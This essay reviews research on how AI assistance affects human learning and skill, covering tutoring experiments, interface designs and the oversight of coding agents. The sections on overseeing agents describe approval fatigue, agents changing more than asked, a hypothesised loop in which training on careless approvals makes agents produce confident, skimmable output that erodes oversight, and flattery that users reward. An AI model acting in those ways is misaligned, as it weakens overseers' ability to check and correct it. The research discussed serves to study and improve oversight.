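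In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. They worked first without help, then with simulated AI help available to two of three groups, and finally without help again. Each request for help revealed where one object belonged and deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on the group, with a solved puzzle earning one point. All three groups improved with practice. The group with the smaller deduction seemed to improve least, gaining 1.32 correct placements a minute against 1.95 for the group with no help, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Their final answers were as accurate as those of the other groups, but they took longer, about 112 seconds a puzzle against 92.

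When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final scores from their performance in the middle phase, the predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for those who had not. Middle-phase performance was misleading in the same way as the Turkish practice scores, on a smaller scale. The share of time people worked alone before asking for help predicted how much they learned, but the number of requests did not once the researchers accounted for that share and for starting ability. This suggests that people should try first and ask later, although people who are good at learning puzzles may also be the ones who like to try first.

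### When the assistant went down

The best evidence that AI can teach people at work comes from outages of the support agents' AI assistant. It occasionally stopped working for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, in one case because an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. During these outages, the agents had to answer customers without its help.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during these outages with the same agents' chats before they had the assistant. Agents who had used it for a month when an outage came were hardly faster than before. After three months they were clearly faster, even without its suggestions. If they had only been relying on the assistant, they should have slowed to their old pace or worse.

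The improvement came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages, no matter how long they had had access to the tool. Roughly the opposite happened with the fractions and the Trio library, where the people who relied on AI most tended to learn least.

The evidence is noisy. Chats during outages were 15–25% shorter than before the assistant arrived, but chats with the assistant working were only 10–15% shorter. Agents are unlikely to be faster without a useful tool than with it, so the outages probably coincided with easier chats. The researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem. They also grouped agents by how closely those agents had followed suggestions, not by experience, so the result does not directly show that the newest agents learned. NBER's *The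 Economics of Generative AI* takes the outages to suggest that the system did not deskill the workforce, which is reasonable for speed but untested for quality.

The way the agents worked may explain why they learned. They remained responsible for every chat and, on average, adopted only 38% of the assistant's suggestions. Even when it was working properly, the assistant offered nothing in 30–40% of chats, so they kept writing their own replies. When they tried a suggestion, they saw how a customer reacted. Their training before the assistant was also poor. Managers reviewed a few chats in a short weekly session and often just told agents to be quicker.

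### Learning from a good example

People can apparently learn from AI's work without doing much themselves. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised without it, although they spent less time and typed less. Members of the public, asked beforehand to predict the result, had expected the AI group to learn less.

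A second experiment explained much of this. Again, writers who had practised with the tool did better than those who had practised alone, but they did no better than writers who had only been shown an AI-written letter that they could not edit. Writers seem to have learned from the example, and working with the tool added nothing measurable. Lira and colleagues call their findings an "existence proof", which is about right, since the findings show that AI can help people learn but not that it usually does.

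AI explanations can also teach maths. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 participants, in which those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% and those with no help by 1.85%. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. This result is much more encouraging than the Turkish one, partly because the comparison group here had no help at all, whereas the Turkish pupils without AI had a teacher's lesson, a textbook and their notes.

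### Why the results differ

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, compares the Turkish pupils with the support agents and suggests that learning depends on what people do with the advice. An agent edits a suggested reply, sees how the customer responds and moves on to the next case. A pupil who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. Tsipursky offers this as a hypothesis, because neither study randomly varied how people used the advice.

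It fits most of the evidence. People who had AI produce the answer generally learned less than people who produced it themselves, whether the task was algebra, fractions or code. The cover letters are the exception, since writers learned from letters they had no part in writing. A likely reason is that a good letter shows writers most of what they need for the next one, such as structure and tone. Likewise, a phrase that calms one angry customer can help with the next. But one of the Turkish practice problems asked for the equation of a line, and the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, doesn't help with the next problem because the skill is in working it out. If this is right, people learn from copying when the finished product shows how to make another one. Judgment is probably more like the algebra than the letters. A finished radiotherapy plan, for example, shows the dose that someone chose but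 not the alternatives they rejected or why.

Feedback also seems to help only when learners have first made an attempt. In the fraction experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, with or without AI. But people who copied the assistant's answers were almost never wrong, so they rarely saw their own mistakes corrected. The Trio learners without AI got feedback from every error message. Still, making an attempt and getting feedback doesn't guarantee extra learning. The guarded tutor asked pupils to show their work and told them whether their answers were right, but those pupils did no better on the exam than pupils with textbooks. Perhaps its hints took them past the step they most needed to struggle with.

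Timing makes the comparison harder. The pupils, the Trio learners and the fraction solvers all took their tests within minutes of practising, while the agents had months to absorb what they saw. The experiments that found harm were too short to show whether a beginner who does badly on a quiz after one hour with a new tool would catch up over a year of using it or fall further behind.

The work people produce with AI is a poor guide to how much they have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete and nothing stops them from using AI. It linked these users to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. Two programmers can get the same results on the website when one has used AI to practise better and the other has used it to avoid practising. Yao's data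 suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit the programmers who used AI to practise better and keep out those who used it to avoid practising, although this is inferred from records, not tested in an experiment.

Supervision matters because people don't reliably avoid using AI when asked. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. The researchers had to recruit from a different platform and check screen recordings to be sure that these participants were working without AI.

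## Which designs protect or build skill?

Because people often use AI even after agreeing not to, some designers let them keep it but change the screen or workflow to leave part of the thinking to them. The guarded tutor in the Turkish school worked this way, as did the display that showed radiotherapy staff how colleagues had handled similar cases. Supporters of augmentation hope such designs can keep people skilled without making the AI much less useful.

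A design can help in three ways, which are easy to confuse. It can reduce automation bias, so that people accept fewer wrong suggestions while the AI is on. It can prevent skill loss, so that they later perform as well unaided as if they had never had the AI. It can also build skill, so that they end up better than if they had practised alone. An oncologist who has to wait half a minute for the program's draft might catch more bad outlines this week without drawing any better next year. Researchers have often tested how designs affect automation bias, but seldom how they affect unaided performance.

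### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A decide-first design makes the person decide on a case before seeing the AI's suggestion, then lets them revise their decision. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, meaning anything that interrupts a snap judgment and makes people think. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose before they had AI.

An early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw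 the suggestion straight away, with an explanation.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so deciding before seeing the suggestion was no better than waiting for it.

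Forcing did not measurably reduce the AI's overall benefit. Across all meals, people using the AI made the best possible swap 33% of the time with forcing and 35% without it, compared with 17% for people with no AI. Buçinca and her co-authors did not test participants without the AI afterwards, so the study measured automation bias but not skill.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, added the missing test. Their participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each nutritional fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions. The first checked whether the person already knew the fact, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned by asking again without help. The researchers scored learning on a scale where 0 means no improvement between the first and last questions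 and 1 means the person got every last question right.

In one of their experiments, 268 people used a decide-first design. They often corrected their answers after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation, but learned almost nothing from them. Their learning score was 0.12, compared with 0.16 for facts where they got no help and were only told whether their answer was right. When the same people answered a question and then read an explanation as feedback, with no AI involved, they scored 0.35.

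The AI's explanations contained the same kind of information, so people had what they needed to learn, but making an attempt first was not enough to produce learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without working through the reasons. Participants also knew that the AI could be wrong and did not find out whether it was, which gave them less reason to remember what it told them.

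In a stricter design, the person and the AI assess each case independently, and a fixed procedure combines their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy more consistently than showing people the AI's advice, and suggests that it may protect human thinking from too much AI influence. That is plausible, because the person gets practice by judging every case in full, but this also means the AI saves them no work. The researchers did not measure skill.

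### Explanations that teach

Gajos and Mamykina had more success when they removed the recommendation. The AI instead gave users a relevant fact, such as that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and left them to work out which meal had more. The idea came partly from research on navigation aids, in which people who saw their position on a map without turn arrows found their way as well as people who had the arrows, and learned more.

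People who got only an explanation from the AI had a learning score of 0.34, compared with 0.14 for facts where they had no help. The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same pattern. When the AI gave both a recommendation and an explanation at the start, people scored 0.21, about the same as with no help. Removing the recommendation did not seem to make the AI less useful at the time, since people improved their answers at least as much with the explanation alone as other participants did with a recommendation.

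This is some of the best evidence for augmentation, because people learned more without making worse decisions. But they learned no more than from answering first and then reading an explanation, which doesn't require AI. The AI in these experiments was also always right, and a wrong explanation might have taught people something false.

The task also made it easy to leave out the recommendation. When one fact settles the question, anyone who reads that fact needs little further reasoning to reach the answer. A radiotherapy plan involves many conflicting considerations, so a doctor who received all of them without a recommendation would have much more left to work out. She might learn more than the participants did from the meals, but she might also take longer or choose a worse plan.

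In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. They asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters such as Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who is not very active, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates, including that it is low-intensity and done in groups. A contrastive explanation begins with the mistake a layperson would probably make, in this case choosing resistance training. It then covers only how the two differ: resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

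The researchers trained a model on choices that other laypeople had made without AI to predict the likely mistake. A user who was about to choose resistance training therefore learns what she overlooked. The AI still gives her its answer, but she has to compare two options instead of just approving one.

After 14 cases, everyone did five more without AI. People who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%, and those who had practised without AI got 32%. These figures are adjusted for how well people did before practising. The contrastive explanations did not make people's decisions less accurate while they were using the AI.

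Another group chose an exercise first and then saw their choice compared with the AI's. They got 43% right, which was not reliably better than the group given ordinary explanations, or reliably worse than the group whose mistakes the model had predicted. Using people's actual choices may not have worked better than predicting them because this group saw fewer comparisons. Whenever someone agreed with the AI, the program had nothing to contrast and showed an ordinary explanation.

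People who saw contrastive explanations scored 15 points higher than people who had practised alone, but two features of the experiment make this weaker evidence that the explanations built skill. The people who practised alone had no explanations to learn from, so a good textbook might have helped them just as much. The researchers also excluded people who scored close to chance or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI, which could have raised those groups' averages. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is fairer, because the exclusion rule applied to both groups.

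Choosing an exercise for Natalie requires weighing her goals against her abilities and preferences, so it takes more judgment than recalling that avocados are fatty. But the question still had one correct answer, which the researchers derived from an expert's rankings. When experts disagree, it would be harder to say what counts as a misconception.

### Planning before handing over the work

These designs suit an AI that advises on a decision. Many people now ask AI to produce a whole document or program, so they have no separate decisions to make first. One response is to have them plan the work before the AI starts.

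In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 American adults wrote two professional briefs with an AI model, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a large company. For the first brief, about half the participants had a planning tool. After they typed their request, a panel opened with fields for the main message, the intended reader, the desired effect on that reader, and the depth of the document. A second panel offered ways to analyse the problem, structure the brief and deal with important considerations. The AI then wrote a draft based on their choices.

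The tool left people to decide what the document was for and how to divide up the work. But the AI did some of the planning by generating the options from their request, so some people may have mostly approved the AI's plan.

People who used the planning tool wrote slightly better briefs, which an AI model scored about 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who scored a sample of 107 briefs, found a larger advantage of 0.44 points. Nobody had the tool for the second brief, but those who had used it before still did slightly better. They also gave the AI clearer instructions, scoring 14.4 out of 39 for how well they stated their goals and broke down the task, compared with 11.1 for the others.

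Three days later, the researchers asked participants what they had written about. Among those who replied, 65% of the people who had used the tool could name a topic when asked about their first brief, compared with 46% of those who had not. Only about half of the participants replied, and naming a topic is a very easy test of memory.

Participants used AI for both briefs, so the experiment did not test whether they had become better writers. They became somewhat better at instructing an AI. That skill is useful, and may become more valuable as AI does more of the work. But it would be little help to someone who had to write the brief alone, just as a dosimetrist who instructs a planning program very well may still be unable to make a plan when the program is down.

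There is some evidence that thinking before consulting AI can improve later work without it. Kewenig and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wong and Qiu in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting ChatGPT. This gave them no immediate advantage, but they gained the most on a later task without AI. Gajos and Mamykina found no such benefit from deciding first, perhaps because picking one of two meals takes only a few seconds and little effort. If so, a decide-first design may need to require more than a quick choice. An oncologist would probably learn more from drawing an outline before seeing the program's than from ticking a box to say whether the case looks difficult.

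### Showing people how they use AI

A designer can also leave the AI's help unrestricted and tell people how they are using it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 British adults practising fractions. Participants did ten practice problems and then a six-problem test, knowing in advance that they would not have AI for the test. The assistant gave hints by default, but gave the full answer to anyone who explicitly asked.

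After each practice problem, some people saw a short AI-written message about how they had used the assistant. It described the help they had asked for, explained what this meant for their practice, and mentioned something to watch for in their understanding of the next problems. For example, if someone had asked for a full solution, the message might point out that reading a solution gives less practice than working one out. A chart also showed who had done the work, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The messages did not tell people how much help to ask for.

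Maier and colleagues also tested a reward of points with no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had used no help or only hints, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to use the assistant with feedback, with the reward, with both or with neither, and a fifth group practised without AI.

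| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct answers in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The odds of asking for a full answer were about half as high in the two groups that had feedback as in the two that had the assistant without it (odds ratio 0.47). The odds of solving a test problem were about 50% higher with feedback (odds ratio 1.51). People with feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with about 60% for people without it. The reward had no significant effect on either outcome.

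These effects are barely statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and 0.98 to 2.33 for test performance, where 1 means no effect. The researchers had decided in advance to use one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. That is legitimate, but both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold under the more common two-sided test.

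People who had no AI solved 65% of the test problems, almost the same as the people with feedback. Maier and colleagues describe the scores as close but did not formally test the difference. Feedback may have prevented a loss of skill, but there is no sign that it helped people learn more than they would have without AI.

It is uncertain whether the assistant alone, without feedback or reward, caused any loss. People in that group scored only three points below people with no AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues found larger losses in most of their experiments, but many of their participants used the assistant mainly to get answers. In the new experiment, fewer than 40% of people with the assistant alone ever asked for a full answer. Making hints the default may therefore have protected learning at least as much as the feedback did. Knowing that the test was coming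 may also have helped.

Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. About the same share of people asked for a full answer at least once with feedback (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%). But after asking for one, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% of the time without it. People did not become measurably better at predicting their own scores, so feedback may have worked more as a nudge than by improving their self-knowledge.

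With the reward, people asked for help less often, but when they did, they still usually asked for the full answer. They also found the work harder than people with feedback did. A penalty for using help can discourage people from asking for a hint that would have taught them something, although the effect might have been different if the points had been worth real money.

### Will people put up with it?

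Many of these designs make the AI less convenient, and people tend to dislike that. In the 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied least on wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted least. Kewenig and colleagues' participants spent 28 minutes on the first brief with the planning tool and 16 minutes without it. Those who used the tool wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. A company that chooses software by asking staff what they like could reject the designs that work best.

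Besides disliking a design, people can avoid the effort it requires. When Kewenig and colleagues removed the planning tool, 40% of all participants pasted much of the task description into the AI instead of writing their own instructions, even though the best briefs could earn a bonus. The figure was 37% among people who had used the tool and 44% among the others, so one session of planning did little to change this. A screen that requires doctors to enter their own answer before seeing the AI's is just as easy to get around, since a hurried doctor can enter anything.

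Users may also switch to another tool. A pupil whose tutor gives only hints can open an ordinary chatbot. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students got round such restrictions, and a study of school writing classes in which withholding answers discouraged weaker pupils and made them more dependent on the system. A hospital has more control than a school because it can decide which planning program its staff use and how the program works, but it has less control over what they ask a chatbot on their phones.

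Supporters of augmentation can best answer these objections by arguing that some designs are effective without being unpleasant or adding much friction. In the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people felt more competent and more in control when they saw the contrastive explanation at the start than when they had to choose first. They also learned at least as much. Maier and colleagues' feedback withholds nothing, so users have less reason to look for another tool. People who received it also did slightly better on the practice problems than people with the assistant alone.

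Designs that demand effort may help some people more than others. When the meal AI was wrong, forcing clearly helped people who enjoy hard thinking find the best swap, but had no clear effect on people who don't. People who enjoy hard thinking also learned more from Gajos and Mamykina's explanations without recommendations. The people most inclined to let AI do their thinking may therefore benefit least from these designs, although Maier and colleagues found no such pattern with feedback.

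A bigger gap in the evidence is that, apart from the survey about the briefs, all of these experiments ended within a single session, and the participants were mostly members of the public doing unfamiliar or elementary tasks. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a design can maintain an experienced oncologist's skills for years. People who read a message about their AI use ten times in one sitting might stop noticing it by the second week, as people do with other warnings, or the repeated reminders might build a better habit than one session can.

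## Is checking the machine's work enough practice?

Most workplaces do not use special designs to keep people thinking. The machine does the task, a person checks the result, and managers assume that checking keeps the person able to do the task. Whether it does depends on how much of the original task is left in the review. The assumption seems reasonable at first sight because an oncologist who reviews twenty bladder outlines a week, for example, still looks at a lot of bladders.

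### Producing an answer and judging one

A doctor outlining a bladder on a blank scan has to recall what its edge looks like and decide where to draw it. She only has to recognise whether the line looks right when she checks a finished outline. Recognition is usually easier than recall, which is why people can pick a name out of a list when they couldn't have produced it themselves. A doctor may therefore still recognise good outlines long after she has begun to struggle to draw one. Recognition also works badly for omissions, because nothing on the screen reminds the reviewer of what is missing.

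A reviewer also starts from someone else's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Automated information can also change where people look and make them cross-check less, according to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. A reviewer who starts from one treatment plan may consider only small changes to it, and so get practice at adjusting plans but not at thinking of alternatives.

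Feedback is also a problem. If a trainee draws a bad outline, the colleague who checks it can tell her, but a reviewer who passes a bad outline often gets no feedback because she was the last check. She learns mainly about the errors she catches, which she could already recognise.

These reasons suggest that review is weaker practice, but they don't show how much weaker. Pilots provide a closer test, because they spend much of their working lives supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested how well airline pilots could still fly by hand. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control remained strong even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position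 without a map display.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these thinking tasks, so attentive supervision may preserve some skill. But the better pilots may have found it easier to stay attentive, and the link is tentative because the study had only 16 pilots.

### What overseeing an agent does to people

If supervision is useful practice only when people pay attention, supervising AI agents may not provide much of it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has her own work to finish while she grants permissions, checks the agent's steps and tries to foresee their consequences. She can't read everything it produces, so she takes shortcuts. They cite research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct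 if it passed its tests.

In their account, this leads to careless approvals, or approval fatigue. Users then lose situation awareness, the understanding of what the system is doing and what that implies, which they need to step in. Their skill also fades because the agent is doing the work, and they become worse at judging its next plan.

Approval fatigue is the best-measured step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

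The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% in the share of testers who refused the command is large. Loss of skill cannot explain it, because nobody forgets within one session what a dangerous command looks like. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

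Users in ordinary work approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people still exercise judgment when they can see what they are being asked to decide. Many permission prompts don't show them this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent do everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and approving prompts like this doesn't make anyone better at programming.

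Care in one kind of checking doesn't seem to carry over to another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running risky commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among less careful reviewers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

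Of the same developers, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agent. But demanding work is not necessarily good practice, and many of them seem to know this, since about half said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

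The evidence for the later steps is thinner. Researchers have studied the loss of situation awareness in older forms of automation since the 1990s. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on self-reports and on a description of developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review". For lasting skill loss, they cite the Polish colonoscopy study, the interviews with radiotherapy staff, and brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people writing essays with AI. None of these studies followed people who oversee agents and later tested them without AI. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight degrades the overseer is therefore well supported for attention during a session, but still a prediction for long-term skill.

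### When careless approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and often judge an agent partly by how users respond to it. If a tired user approves a plan without reading it, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training favours similar plans, whether or not that plan was any good. Over many rounds, the agent could come to produce whatever tired people approve, even if the developer never intended it. Confident summaries and oversimplified plans, for example, are easy to skim, and would encourage the next user to read even less.

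Some evidence supports parts of the loop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If so, approval is a poor measure of quality. Mitchell and colleagues also cite work by Cheng and others showing that people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them, so users can reward behaviour that weakens their judgment.

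But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and give no example of an agent that became harder to oversee in this way. The loop would also require developers to train on approvals without checking them against a better measure of quality. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of tiring.

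### Objections and replies

One objection Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. They add that reports of difficulty are increasing and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

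Usage data support this objection more than the reply implies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic suggests that they may have developed better instincts for when to step in. They may instead interrupt more because they no longer stop the agent at approval prompts. People interrupted for many reasons, such as the agent being slow or hanging, and the data don't show whether they caught the errors that mattered.

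Another objection is that the problem is poor tools, and that better explanations and clearer records of the agent's actions will solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are tools. But they argue that explanations only help people who read them critically, an ability they expect AI use to weaken, and that a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. No interface can fully make up for a session that is too long or a reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise. This seems right, although tools may still help a lot. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a display of what the agent had changed were less likely to let through destructive commands or access to sensitive files. But careful people may be more likely to open that display.

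The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, that current rules require oversight, and that any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. A milder objection is that users can train bad behaviour away by giving it low ratings. Mitchell and colleagues reply that tired users may give high ratings to outputs that weaken oversight, but this reply depends on the unproven loop. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as another reason not to count on human feedback to correct the models. This trend also weakens their loop, since careless human approvals would then have less influence.

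### Watching the reviewer

If reviewers can lose attention or skill without noticing, an employer may want to check on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, or that doesn't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. Other signs are that the reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often, or stops asking for more information when the stakes go up. An employer can also plant errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them.

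Most of these signs are ambiguous. A reviewer may get faster because she has become more expert, and she may disagree less because the agent has improved. Planted errors are more informative because the employer knows the right answer. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake threats to X-rays of real bags. If the employer tells reviewers what they missed, planted errors would also give them the feedback that ordinary review lacks, so the test might also be practice.

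Doctors rarely face regular tests of this general kind. *Flight rules for clinical AI* names the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease as one of the few that regularly measure their human graders' performance. But even a good score on planted errors shows only that someone can review the AI's work. She might still be unable to do the task without it.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance. An employer could collect the data to support reviewers and later use it to rank or dismiss them. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer who knows her employer records her review time can leave a case open without working on it, and one who needs to show some disagreement can reject a few harmless suggestions.

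Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, and they leave how to balance benefit against intrusion to further research. An employer could promise to keep the results out of performance reviews, as the hospital in the radiotherapy study did with its staff's notes, but that promise would be hard to keep if a doctor repeatedly missed planted errors of a kind that could kill a patient.

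### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

People in the loop can do very different amounts of work. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 244 consultants. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, identifies them as junior staff at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant received interview notes and business data for three brands of a fictional company, and wrote a memo advising its chief executive which brand to invest in. They could use a tool based on GPT-4 however they liked. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was. They also analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and interviewed participants afterwards.

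| Way of working | Share of consultants | What they did | What they learned, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Worked with the AI at every stage, questioning and revising its output | How to work with AI, but little about business analysis |
| Centaur | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and used the AI for background, methods and polishing | More about business analysis, but little about working with AI |
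| Self-automator | 27% | Gave the AI the whole task and accepted its output with few or no changes | Neither |

The centaurs recommended the right brand most often. One asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The cyborgs wrote memos as persuasive as the centaurs' but were less accurate. The self-automators wrote less persuasive memos, and 44% of them handed in the AI's output unchanged.

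An organisation that looked only at the paperwork would count all 244 as humans in the loop. Candelon and colleagues warn that acceptance rates can also hide differences in how people worked, since a cyborg who accepts a much-revised draft looks the same in the data as a self-automator who accepts the first one.

Cyborgs were the most active reviewers. They challenged the AI, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its work, but they were sometimes persuaded when it confidently defended a wrong answer. Candelon and colleagues say that cyborgs maintained their business expertise, while Walsh reports that they gained little. In both accounts, the people who improved at the underlying work were those who did the analysis themselves, which is what we would expect if producing an answer is better practice than judging one.

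This is weak evidence about skill, though. The researchers used the exchanges and interviews to infer what people had learned, and the accounts describe no test of unaided performance. A single task is too short to show that anyone maintained or lost expertise. The consultants also chose how to work, so the centaurs, only about 34 people, may have known more at the start, which would explain both their accuracy and their restraint.

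### What review does teach

People who check a machine's work every day learn which mistakes it tends to make and when to look more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). To notice these problems, a developer has to know what the work is for and what a sensible solution looks like, so she is exercising judgment even if she writes none of the code.

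It is also a skill worth having. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts understanding how AI models behave and fail among the abilities that oversight increasingly requires. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers behind the consulting study, called what the cyborgs had learned "another valuable skill" and wanted employees to develop both kinds of expertise.

But some of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. An oncologist may learn that her outlining program confuses left and right when a patient lies face down, but that stops being useful once the vendor fixes the fault. The next version may fail in ways she hasn't seen. To catch an unfamiliar error, she has to know what a correct outline looks like, and she learned that by drawing outlines. A trainee who has only reviewed outlines could memorise the program's usual mistakes and still miss one nobody had warned her about.

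## Does skill need real stakes?

A hospital could give trainees old scans and have them draw the outlines by hand, but nothing would depend on the result. Some critics of augmentation think this is a serious flaw, because people learn to judge by making decisions that matter and answering for them.

The critics' argument applies even to a decide-first design, in which the doctor works through the case herself before she sees the program's answer. Since the program will probably catch her mistakes, critics would expect her to take less care and learn less from them than a doctor with nothing to fall back on. A better interface can't fix this, because the problem is the safety the program provides.

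### Where the argument comes from

Aristotle held that people become brave by doing brave things, just as they learn to build by building. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, points out that he thought a virtuous person must not only act rightly but also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. Someone who approves whatever a machine proposes can act rightly without meeting any of the other conditions. But Aristotle's argument is that people learn by doing things themselves, and those things need not be dangerous. He also noted that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why people need teachers.

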